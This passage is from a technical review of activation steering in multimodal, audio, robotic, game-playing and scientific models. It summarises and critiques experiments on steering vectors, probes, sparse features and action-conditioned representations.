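where the u's are perpendicular and the other eigenvalues are smaller than 1. Over many layers the smaller terms shrink, which leaves u₁ as a stable "backbone". Tian and colleagues found that λ₂ moves closer to 1 in deeper layers, so the other terms contribute more there. They argue that these terms distinguish concepts, and that subtracting two contrasting prompts isolates them.

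The formula requires the attention matrix A to be symmetric. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so A is symmetric only if every token attends to itself alone. Suppose there are two tokens with values 4 and 0. The first attends only to itself, and the second divides its attention equally between the two. Attention then gives 4 and 2, and repeating the step moves the second value toward 4. The backbone term would instead give both tokens the average, 2. The argument also applies the same attention matrix repeatedly and leaves out the MLPs and the running total.

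Even without these problems, the theory wouldn't explain why honesty should have a direction, or why adding that direction should change the answer. The eigenvector u₁ has one entry per token, whereas a concept direction has one entry per dimension of the activation. The theory could explain why tokens become more alike with depth, which fits the measured cosine of over 0.98 between attention outputs and u₁.

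### Fixed and input-dependent vectors

Parekh and colleagues compared fixed and input-dependent steering vectors in LLaVA-1.5. For each training question, they appended a desired response and, separately, an undesired one, recorded the last token's activation in the language model each time, and subtracted the undesired activation from the desired one. The fixed vector is the average of these differences. Their method, Learn to Steer, trains a small network to predict each question's difference vector from the activation at the end of the question. For reference, they also steered with the question's actual difference vector, which requires knowing the desired response in advance. In every case, they added the vector to the answer tokens' activations at one layer.

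| Measure | Unsteered | Random vector | Fixed vector | Predicted vector | Actual vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 27.6% | 18.3% | 16.1% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Answers that refer the user to an expert | 25.0% | 22.4% | 32.9% | 39.5% | 38.2% |
| Accuracy on whether an object is present: random objects | 84.1% | 83.7% | 83.5% | 87.7% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy: common objects | 80.2% | 80.1% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 88.3% |
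| Accuracy: misleading objects | 77.0% | 71.2% | 76.2% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

On the safety questions, the model should decline harmful requests but recommend an expert for legal, financial or medical advice. A single average vector mixes these two behaviours. A fixed vector computed only from the contrast for harmful requests gave 8.9% unsafe answers, almost as few as the predicted vectors, but only 27.6% referrals. Two fixed vectors and a rule for choosing between them might therefore do about as well as the predicted vectors. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 76 questions, which would make the predicted vectors' lead in referrals only five answers.

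The fixed vector didn't help on the questions about objects. Parekh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of objects. Another likely reason is that half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so the differences may largely cancel in the average. Predicting a question's vector is then close to predicting its answer, and part of the gain may come from extracting the answer from the activation more accurately than the model does. In free descriptions, two measures of invented objects fell by only about one percentage point each.

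SteerVLM computes a separate change for every token, layer and dimension. Its input includes the activations for a target statement and its converse, such as "Learning new skills is overwhelming" and "Learning new skills is exciting". On five such pairs in LLaVA-1.5, its descriptions scored 0.71 out of 1 for following the target, compared with 0.57 for a fixed difference-in-means vector. SteerVLM also raised accuracy at judging whether an object is present from 84.5% to 86.4%. The fixed vector lowered it to 56.2%, and its scores resembled those from always answering "yes".

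This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting to the input, because the training data also differed. Sivakumar and colleagues trained their module on a dataset built from 61,391 images with written target responses, while the fixed vectors for the five pairs came from 150 examples each. The experiment by Parekh and colleagues isolates this benefit better, since its fixed and predicted vectors come from the same contrasts.

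### A nearly perfect detector that barely steers

The gap between reading and steering in language models also appears in models that combine language with images. *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as "What is the man holding?" about pictures with several men. The desired response asks which man the user means or gives an answer for each. In three models of about 8 billion parameters, the difference in means at the layers used for steering was 99.2–100% accurate at separating such responses from ones that pick a man arbitrarily.

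Yet no model asked for clarification in more than 20% of ambiguous cases when steered with the vector alone. Qwen3-VL asked in 3% of cases with the vector alone, 44% with an instruction alone, and 92% with both. The vector seems to strengthen behaviour the instruction has already started. The detection test may also have been easier than the steering task, since its responses were multiple-choice options while the steered answers were free text.

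Across models and tasks, combining the instruction with steering also produced the cautious behaviour unnecessarily, on 66.3% of clear questions. Riedler and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to predict from activations whether a question was ambiguous, and reversed the vector when the classifier predicted that it was clear. This lowered the rate of cautious behaviour on clear questions to 17.0% and raised the share of all questions handled appropriately from 59.0% to 77.0%. The vector came from two written responses to the same picture, so in this method the picture mainly determines when to steer.

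### Text tokens, image tokens or both

To get closer to the visual information, an experimenter can steer the image tokens inside the language model. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, compared this with steering text tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They describe each layer's activations as 8,192 overlapping clouds, each with a centre μ and ten main directions of spread. Some clouds contain mostly image tokens and others mostly text tokens. Steering moves the chosen tokens partway toward a centre:

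x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

The change, α(μ − x), depends on the starting point x, so it moves x toward μ rather than adding the same vector each time. A language model then rated the output on fluency and how well it expressed the concept, with a combined score from 0 to 2.

In layer 8 of LLaVA, moving image tokens toward the centre of an image cloud scored 1.31, and moving them toward the centre of a text cloud scored 1.24. Moving text tokens toward an image cloud scored 0.92. Concepts found in one medium can therefore affect the output when tokens of the other are moved toward them.

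This transfer doesn't require image and text tokens to share clouds. None of LLaVA's clouds contained a substantial share of both kinds of token at layer 8, while 472 did at layer 29. Later layers evidently respond to text-like activations at image positions, even where image tokens don't normally have them.

When Kachko and colleagues steered image tokens, the picture was plain grey, and at the highest strength only a fifth of the original activation remained. This was closer to adding a concept to an empty picture than to editing an existing one, so the experiment also doesn't test whether steering can change what the model detects in a photograph.

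The difference-in-means vector that Kachko and colleagues computed from sentences scored only 0.09 in the condition where image clouds scored 1.31. This suggests that a text vector doesn't automatically work on image tokens, but it doesn't show how a vector computed from pictures would perform. All these figures use the best steering strength for each concept, which makes every method look more reliable than it would be at a fixed strength.

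Image and text activations can also correspond even when they point in different directions. Kachko and colleagues matched pictures, printed class names and typed class names for 1,000 ImageNet classes. In several middle-layer comparisons, they found the right match less than 1% of the time using raw cosine similarity, but more than 27% of the time using coordinates that record which cloud of activations each one belongs to and where it lies within that cloud.

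### Steering a count

In Llama 3.2 Vision, image information enters the language model through extra attention layers. Zhang (2026), in *AROMA*, steered one attention head in these layers to correct the model's counting. Halving the head's output lowered the expected count in 91% of test pictures, and increasing the output by half raised it in 91%. Four of the output's 128 dimensions accounted for about 90% of its effect on the count but only about 10% of its squared length. The directions with the largest activations are therefore poor candidates for steering.

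Zhang then took 112 pictures that the model had miscounted and tried to move each answer to the correct number. The method calculates which small change would most efficiently raise the correct number above the strongest alternative, takes a short step, and recalculates. Within 20 steps it reached the correct number in 81% of cases. When it kept the first direction throughout, with steps of the same lengths, it did so in only 15%. That first direction was specific to each picture, so the failure cannot be due only to the difficulty of finding one vector for all pictures.

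In an older model, Idefics-9B, the figures were 53.2% and 2.8%. Linear predictions of how the expected count would change were nearly exact in this model, so strong curvature doesn't explain why the fixed direction failed. Zhang points to changes in which answer competes with the target. For example, pushing the model away from seven and toward four may make five the most likely answer.

In these experiments, the system was given the correct count as its target. When it had to choose its own targets, accuracy on 7,992 new questions rose only from 65.2% to 65.7%. Simply answering "zero" whenever the model gave zero a high enough probability added 1.5 percentage points. Steering the model to a given count was therefore less of an obstacle than determining the correct count.

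### Rotating directions from one model into another

If different models arrange concepts in the same way, a direction found in text might work on images after a change of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this with directions defined by their effect on the output. Let u be the vector that a model uses to score a word, and J the average derivative of the final activation with respect to an earlier one. The word's vector at the earlier layer is

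v = Jᵀu

For a small push, v is the direction that raises the word's score fastest on average.

Murphy and Brostow map these vectors from model A to model B with a rotation, which may include a reflection, fitted on words that both models share. Suppose A has (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.8, 0.6) for "puppy", while B has (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) for the same words. A counterclockwise quarter turn maps both correctly. If "elephant" is (0, 1) in A, the same turn gives a predicted vector of (−1, 0) in B, although "elephant" was not used in the fit. The prediction works only if the angles between words are similar in both models.

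Angles usually depend on the choice of coordinates, as Yao and colleagues stress. Murphy and Brostow reply that the models they study normalise the running vector before using it. Because of that step, only rotations and uniform changes of scale leave the network's function unaltered, so the angles are a property of that function.

In the main experiment, the researchers subtracted the "dog" vector from the "elephant" vector in Llama 3.1, a model trained only on text. They rotated the result and added it to patch tokens in the last block of Qwen3-VL's image encoder. Qwen3-VL then identified a dog in a photograph as an elephant. When they steered one half of a picture of two dogs side by side, the answer changed only for that half. The table compares rotated vectors with the receiving model's own vectors.

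| Test | Rotated vector | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL names the new object in the steered half | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL names the new object in a whole picture | 87% | 99% |
| The image generator SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 89% |
| Rise in a vision transformer's log-odds for a class, vector from a language model | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| Rise in a language model's log-odds for a word, vector from a vision transformer | 3.1 | 15.7 |

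The Qwen3-VL results best address the difficulty of the language backbone, because the steering is applied before the language model and its effect depends on where in the picture it is applied. Answers about visual attributes also changed to fit the new object in 74% of cases, compared with 6% without steering. The vector had less effect on grey or unrelated pictures, so its effect also depends on what the picture contains.

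However, the language model helps define the vectors. Murphy and Brostow find Qwen3-VL's word vectors by tracing its answers back through the language model to the patches, so these vectors are, by construction, the changes to patches that make the language model output a word. When they instead compared average patch activations with activations in text models, they found no detectable similarity in geometry. SDXL is even weaker evidence because the vectors enter through its text encoders.

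The vision transformers in the table avoid this problem because all 19 learned to classify ImageNet pictures without any text. Transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of a vision transformer and a language model. The rise of 3.1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 22, but it is only 20–23% of the rise produced by the receiving model's own vector. About two-thirds of the rise was shared with related classes, so a vector for one breed of dog may mostly make the network favour dogs in general.

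An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better than a rotation here, reaching 23–27% of the effect of the receiver's own vector. The models' geometries therefore match up to a rotation mainly in the part that any linear map can transfer, and that part is small here. DINO models matched no better than networks with random layers. The match in CLIP and SigLIP 2 disappeared after Murphy and Brostow removed what the models' text encoders could explain, so training toward words or human labels may be necessary for this kind of transfer.

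### Redirecting attention to a sound

In *Steering Where to Listen*, Lin and Lee (2026) steered two audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They gave the model the same recording with two different instructions, such as "Focus on the meaningful part of the audio" and "Focus on the entire audio", and took the difference between the activations at the last token. In Qwen2-Audio, adding the resulting vectors clearly increased the share of attention on the audio tokens, especially in later layers. This share barely changed when they gave the instruction as a prompt instead, or when they used a vector from the contrast between sound and silence.

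They also used steering to find where a sound occurs. Each of 500 test recordings contained three clips of about five seconds, for example a cat, a dog and someone speaking French. To find the cat clip, they computed a vector from a question about where the cat is and a general instruction. They then added the vector and looked for the stretch of audio whose share of attention grew most.

| Method | Qwen2-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
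|---|---|---|
| Attention change under steering | 60.9% | 68.7% |
| Asking the model for the start time | 31.8% | 46.8% |
| Random position | 27.7% | 27.7% |

Each figure is the share of the true interval that a method's answer covers. Audio Flamingo 3 did well on clips at the beginning and end of recordings, but it scored 48.3% on the middle clip, not far above the 41.6% expected from a random position.

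The inputs used to compute the vectors differ only in their text, and the vectors act inside the language model. They come from a token that has already received information from the recording, so they may contain the cat's position as well as the request to look for it. Lin and Lee don't test whether asking about the cat in an ordinary prompt would shift attention among the three clips in the same way. The result shows that the models contain information about timing that is missing from their written answers, but it doesn't establish whether sounds have steerable directions.

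Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) report a related result for speech in *Linear script representations in speech foundation models enable zero-shot transliteration*. They find linear directions for script, the writing system of a transcript, and use them to transcribe speech in another script without training for that task. Script is a property of the written output, so this too is closer to steering language than to steering how a model processes sound.

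### Linear image information that the full model doesn't use

A language model may not make good use of a concept even when the image encoder represents it linearly. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) tested this with visual puzzles. Each puzzle has six pictures that follow a rule, such as showing a person jumping on a motorcycle, and six that don't. The model has to decide whether a thirteenth picture follows the rule.

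The comparison classifier averages the encoder's vectors for each group of six pictures and assigns the new picture to the group whose average is closer. This is nearly the same as computing a new difference in means for each puzzle. The paper calls the classifier's accuracy the linear separability ceiling, although a better linear classifier might exceed it. Across eight models and two sets of puzzles, most full models did no better than this classifier did using their own image vectors.

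The table shows accuracy on one set of puzzles. The last column applies the same classifier to the language model's final activations.

| Model | Full model's answer | Classifier on encoder output | Classifier on final activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 79.4% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 93.6% | 86.8% | 74.8% |

Pixtral's language model makes the two groups easier to separate linearly. Qwen's makes them harder to separate but still gives better answers than either classifier, so Vompa and colleagues conclude that Qwen's model computes the answer non-linearly. The best layer for reading a visual concept may therefore come well before the model's decision, and a probe on the final activations could miss information that the model has already used.

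Phi 3.5 Vision left much of the linear information in its image encoder's output unused. It solved 59.0% of the puzzles, while the linear classifier on that output solved 84.0%. Arranging the same pictures differently in the prompt raised the model's accuracy to 79.4%. Training a few extra input vectors, placed after the pictures so that they couldn't alter the image representations, raised it to 94.2%. Retraining the image encoder along with the language model improved accuracy no more than retraining the language model alone.

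On puzzles about relations between people and objects, the extra vectors raised Phi's accuracy from 52.1% to 63.2%, still below the classifier's 71.9%. Reaching 78.6% required changing the model's weights. Strengthening a concept in the encoder may do little in such cases, since the language model already receives the information but doesn't use it.

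## Steering robots, game players and scientific models

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction into movements, usually in short sequences called action chunks. Researchers can therefore check steering with a physical measurement, such as how many centimetres higher the arm moves. They can do a similar check on game-playing models, because the rules determine which moves are legal.

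### Why height is harder than gender

A height vector changes a robot's next movement, which changes the arm's position, the camera images and therefore the next activation. By contrast, using a gender vector to turn "king" into "queen" doesn't change what either word means.

The effect of a steering vector on a robot arm depends on how the model reacts to its own altered movements. For example, if the vector lifts the arm by an extra centimetre at every step, and the model corrects half of any excess height before the next step, the arm settles 2 cm above its usual path. If the model corrects only a tenth, the arm settles 10 cm above it, and if the model corrects nothing, the arm keeps rising.

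Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, adapt the hypothesis to this setting. They ask whether an activation can predict a quantity ψ, such as a mug's height, after the robot carries out an action chunk u. If x is the current state and F_u(x) the state afterwards, they require

ψ(F_u(x)) = λ(x) · γ(u)

Here λ(x) is the activation and γ(u) is a probe vector that depends on the chunk. An ordinary probe is the special case in which the robot does nothing.

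To build γ(u), they describe each chunk by its signature, a list of numbers that record how much of each motion it contains and in what order. Take a cart that can turn and drive forward. Turning by 0.5 and then driving 1 metre moves it about 0.5 metres sideways, while driving first and turning afterwards doesn't move it sideways at all. Both chunks contain the same total turning and driving, but the entry for "turning before driving" is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. If the cart starts at sideways position p with heading θ, its new position for small angles is

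(p, θ, 1) · (1, total driving, turning before driving)

The first vector depends only on the state and the second only on the actions. Jeong and colleagues proved that for a broad class of smooth physical systems, some finite vector λ(x) makes any finite set of quantities readable in this way, to any desired accuracy. The theorem does not show that robot models learn such a representation.

### The monotonicity guarantee

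For steering, Jeong and colleagues assume that a robot model chooses among chunks much as a language model chooses among words. The probability of a chunk is proportional to

μ(u) exp(λ · S(u))

where S(u) is the chunk's signature and μ(u) is a fixed preference. If the quantity has an exact probe, adding α times the right vector to λ multiplies each chunk's probability by exp(αψ), up to a common factor. Chunks that lift the mug higher therefore become more likely, and the expected height can't fall. It rises at a rate equal to the variance of the height across the chunks.

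For example, suppose the model is equally likely to leave the mug at height 0 or height 1. The expected height is 0.5 at α = 0, 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.88 at α = 2. It cannot exceed 1, because steering only changes the odds among the available chunks.

The team simulated the cart with 671 possible chunks. Its expected sideways position rose from 0 to 0.134 at strength 4 and 0.255 at strength 8, and eventually levelled off at 0.688 as strength increased further. This confirms the algebra, but only in a system built to satisfy its assumptions. The guarantee also covers only one chunk from a fixed state, so it leaves out the repeated feedback that makes robots harder to steer than language models.

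### Moving mugs with OpenVLA-OFT

Jeong and colleagues then tested OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained robot model, on a simulated task of putting two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 moments, they tried the chunk the model produced and 31 variations of it.

An ordinary probe for the white mug's current height explained only 64% of the variance in its height after the action chunk. Adding a term for the effect of the actions raised this to 95%, and raised the figure for the yellow-and-white mug from 62% to 96%. A linear readout predicted how far each chunk would move the mugs almost as well as neural networks did. But the comparison doesn't include an untrained robot model, so it doesn't show how much the linear readout's accuracy depends on training.

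To steer, they changed the final activations, which a small network called the action head converts into movements. The probe's weights say how the quantity depends on the signature, not how the activation should change. To convert one into the other, the team used

steering direction = Jᵀp

where p holds the probe's weights on the signature in the current state, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the signature with respect to the activation. The table shows the median change in millimetres between the strongest negative and the strongest positive push. "Probe alone" leaves out the action head.

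| Quantity | Simulator's own gradient | Probe with action head | Probe alone | Probe for current value | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the arm | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 | 0.6 |
| Height of the white mug | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the arm to the yellow-and-white mug | 9.4 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | −0.4 |

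The probe for the white mug's current height is accurate, yet steering with it lowers the mug. Jeong and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that steering may make the model represent the mug as higher than it should be, so the arm lowers it to compensate.

A working direction in each state is unsurprising, because any smooth function rises along its own gradient if the push is small enough, and these pushes were at most 4% of the activation's length. The more informative result is that the direction could be computed from the probe and the action head, without a simulator. But it is recomputed for every state, so the experiment doesn't show that height has a single direction across states. Jeong and colleagues also acknowledge that their monotonicity theorem doesn't apply to OpenVLA-OFT, which always outputs the same chunk for a given activation.

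They also steered continuously for 2.4 seconds, recomputing the direction before each chunk. The arm ended up 20 cm from the white mug when steered away from it, 11.8 cm without steering, and 9 cm when steered toward it. When they steered toward the yellow-and-white mug instead, the arm still went for the white one, on a slightly different path.

### Neurons for "slow" and "up"

An earlier method, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), uses the model's vocabulary to find directions. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the running total, scaled by the neuron's activity. The researchers compared these vectors with the vocabulary to see which words each neuron promotes. They then picked 10 or 20 neurons for a concept such as "slow" and held their activity at a constant value.

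In simulation, steering with neurons for "fast" produced movements 27.7% larger on average than steering with neurons for "slow". On a real arm, the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements. Random neurons had little effect, as did the "high" and "fast" neurons. The researchers suggest that the model may already represent its normal movements as high and fast.

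In the speed test on the real arm, Häon and colleagues calculated the steered movements but had the arm carry out only the unsteered ones, so that they could compare methods on identical inputs. The test therefore doesn't show how steering works when steered movements change the model's later inputs. The team had also trained the model on demonstrations at varied speeds and heights, without labelling them. The speed result suggests that words learned before robot training stay connected to movement, but the team assumed that each concept has a direction and didn't measure this.

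### Adjusting the strength during a task

A constant push can ruin a task that needs both large and small movements. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a controller that compares the measured height or speed with a target and adjusts the push at every step. They trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, with rewards for both steering and completing the task. The table averages their results over four sets of simulated tasks in which they tried to raise the arm or speed it up.

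| Method | Height | Success when steering height | Speed | Success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Constant strength of 20 | 0.76 m | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| Feedback controller | 0.79 m | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 0.79 m | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

In these tasks, feedback left average height and speed almost unchanged, and the strong constant push lowered both, although Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback steers the behaviour while preserving success. The choice of neurons may partly explain these results, because they came from a search for six motion words that included both "up" and "down", and the feedback controller set them all to the same value. The learned controller did better on another set of tasks, where it raised speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%.

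Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, let a linear probe set the strength. If the probe's reading is already within a target range, they change nothing. Otherwise they add the smallest vector that brings it to the edge of the range:

change = (nearest allowed reading − current reading) × w / ‖w‖²

where w holds the probe's weights. This guarantees only the reading, so they tested the behaviour separately on the robot model π0.5. The last three rows of the table come from a real arm, with 50 trials per method.

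| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Prompt | Häon's neurons | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick glass, not plastic, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

This is the strongest evidence here that one linear direction can control a robot's behavior. Probe weights, which steered poorly in AxBench, worked well, perhaps because the steering strength adapted to each input. The team compared several methods but did not test a random vector with the same adaptive strength. For the banana and glass tasks, they counted only whether the arm picked up the right object. For simple limits on how high the arm lifts an object, directly restricting its commanded movements also worked well.

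Buurmeijer and colleagues also tested what linear probes could read from four robot models. The probes explained 81–100% of the variance in the arm's position but much less of the variance in its commanded movements. Some of these models receive the arm's position as an input, so recovering it is weak evidence of what they learned.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes a robot navigation model that sometimes reasons in words before moving. Adding an average difference vector raised the frequency of reasoning from about 12% to 100%, while with random vectors it was 3% or below. Vectors computed in simulation also helped a real robot recover from mistakes, though a person had to notice each mistake and switch the steering on. Because the vector triggers written reasoning, this is close to steering a language model.

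### A goal or a place

A vector that makes a robot reach for a mug may represent the mug or the mug's usual location. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* by recording activations during one task and inserting them during another. They replaced whole activations in two layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movements.

In 99.6% of cases, the robot's movements followed the recorded task more closely than the one in front of it. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. On a real arm, the team also moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on nothing or picked up whatever was there, because the activations contained coordinates rather than an instruction to find the object. Two other robot models followed the recording in only 52% and 57% of cases.

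The result points to a risk in computing steering vectors, although replacing whole activations doesn't test linearity. If the mug is in the same place in every recording, the difference in means may capture the location instead of the mug. Testing the vector with the mug elsewhere would show which it captured, just as a dirt vector computed from kitchen data can be tested on carpets.

Grant and colleagues also found that information a linear probe can read from a model may not control what the model does. A probe could tell different kinds of prompt apart with over 99% accuracy, but when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Removing a single sparse-autoencoder feature had no effect in 28–92% of combinations of concept and task, depending on the model, possibly because several features carry the same information.

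### More than one dimension

A position in a room has three coordinates, so a single direction can't fully represent it. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders with dictionaries in which each feature has three directions instead of one. The researchers put two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the robot to pick up one, and edited features to redirect it to the other. The accompanying table shows the effect of these edits in new scenes as a share of the effect of replacing the full activations.

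| What the edit changes | Three-direction features | Effect | Single-direction features | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the object's name | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| What the image shows | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Where to reach | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The larger features are fewer, but each has three dimensions, so the ordinary autoencoder used fewer directions in total in every row. It also did better on the image edit, and one ordinary feature was nearly enough to redirect the reach. However, the larger features better predicted variables such as the arm's position, so they may be more useful for interpretation than for this kind of steering.

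Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steer toward a subspace without adding a vector. They record activations from successful and failed attempts, then shrink every direction except those that vary a lot in successes and little in failures. If a direction has variance s, the filter for one group multiplies it by

s / (s + a⁻²)

where a sets how much the filter keeps. With a = 1, a variance of 9 gives 0.9 and a variance of 0.11 gives about 0.1. A direction with 0.9 in successes and 0.1 in failures keeps 82% of its strength in the combined filter, while one with 0.9 in both keeps only 10%.

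Miao and colleagues report that their filter raised success rates by over 20 percentage points in simulation and over 40 on real robots, more than steering with a difference in means did. They conclude that the models represent success in several dimensions. But the filter subtracts each group's average before measuring variance, so it ignores the difference between the two groups' averages, which a steering vector uses. Its advantage may therefore come partly from using different information, not only from having more dimensions. The team used partly trained models for two of the three simulated benchmarks because fully trained ones rarely failed.

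### Othello, chess and mazes

The small transformer Othello-GPT has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that the model's representation of the board looked non-linear until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each stone "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" instead of black or white.

Whether a feature appears to be represented linearly can depend on the label the researcher chooses. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, m and t, where m is 1 if a stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and t is 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. Black stones are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white stones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colours, because colour is the product of m and t, but a line can separate the stones by owner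 because m alone encodes ownership.

Nanda and colleagues also shifted activations along the probe's direction to change a stone's owner. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is a demanding test because flipping one stone can make some moves legal and others illegal.

Karvonen (2024) extended this work to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. A model trained on game records also represented the players' skill, and adding a skill vector raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. This vector changes how well the model plays rather than its representation of the position, because skill isn't part of the board.

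In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) steered a convolutional network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and took the difference between the activations. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. They also found eleven channels that track the cheese's location, and could partly redirect the mouse by editing them.

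Two mazes can be identical except for the cheese, while two photographs rarely differ in only one object. The network's activations form a map of the maze, so placing the cheese in another corner changes different entries. The vector therefore represents cheese at a particular place, much like the coordinates in π0.5, rather than a general desire for cheese.

### Time series, proteins and fluids

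In models of scientific data, concepts have no corresponding words, so researchers usually find directions by comparing groups of examples. Wiliński and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, studied transformers that forecast or reconstruct sequences of measurements. They generated artificial sequences with and without a trend or a repeating cycle, and computed steering vectors from the difference in activations. Adding a vector gave the output a trend or cycle that the input lacked. They also measured how linearly separable the two groups were at different layers. These measurements support linear separability, but not the stronger claim that a trend adds the same vector to the activations for every sequence.

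Protein language models treat a protein as a string of amino acids. In *Steering Protein Language Models* (2025), Huang and colleagues computed the difference between a model's mean activations on proteins with and without a desired property, such as stability at high temperatures. They added this difference to the model's activations while it generated new sequences. Steered sequences scored better than unsteered ones, but the scores came from other models that predict the property from the sequence, so they don't show that the proteins would be more stable in a laboratory. The method assumes that the same direction represents the property across proteins, but it doesn't require testing that assumption.

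In *Physics Steering*, Fear and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a model that simulates physical systems. Injecting the difference between simulations with and without a feature, such as vortices in a fluid, could create or remove that feature. Some vectors also affected simulations of other physical systems. That transfer is better evidence for a shared direction than success within one system, though it doesn't measure how closely the directions in different systems agree.

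Researchers can also check whether a steered fluid simulation still conserves mass and momentum, as real flows do. This is a stricter test than whether the flow looks realistic. A vector that added realistic-looking vortices but broke these laws would produce a physically impossible flow.
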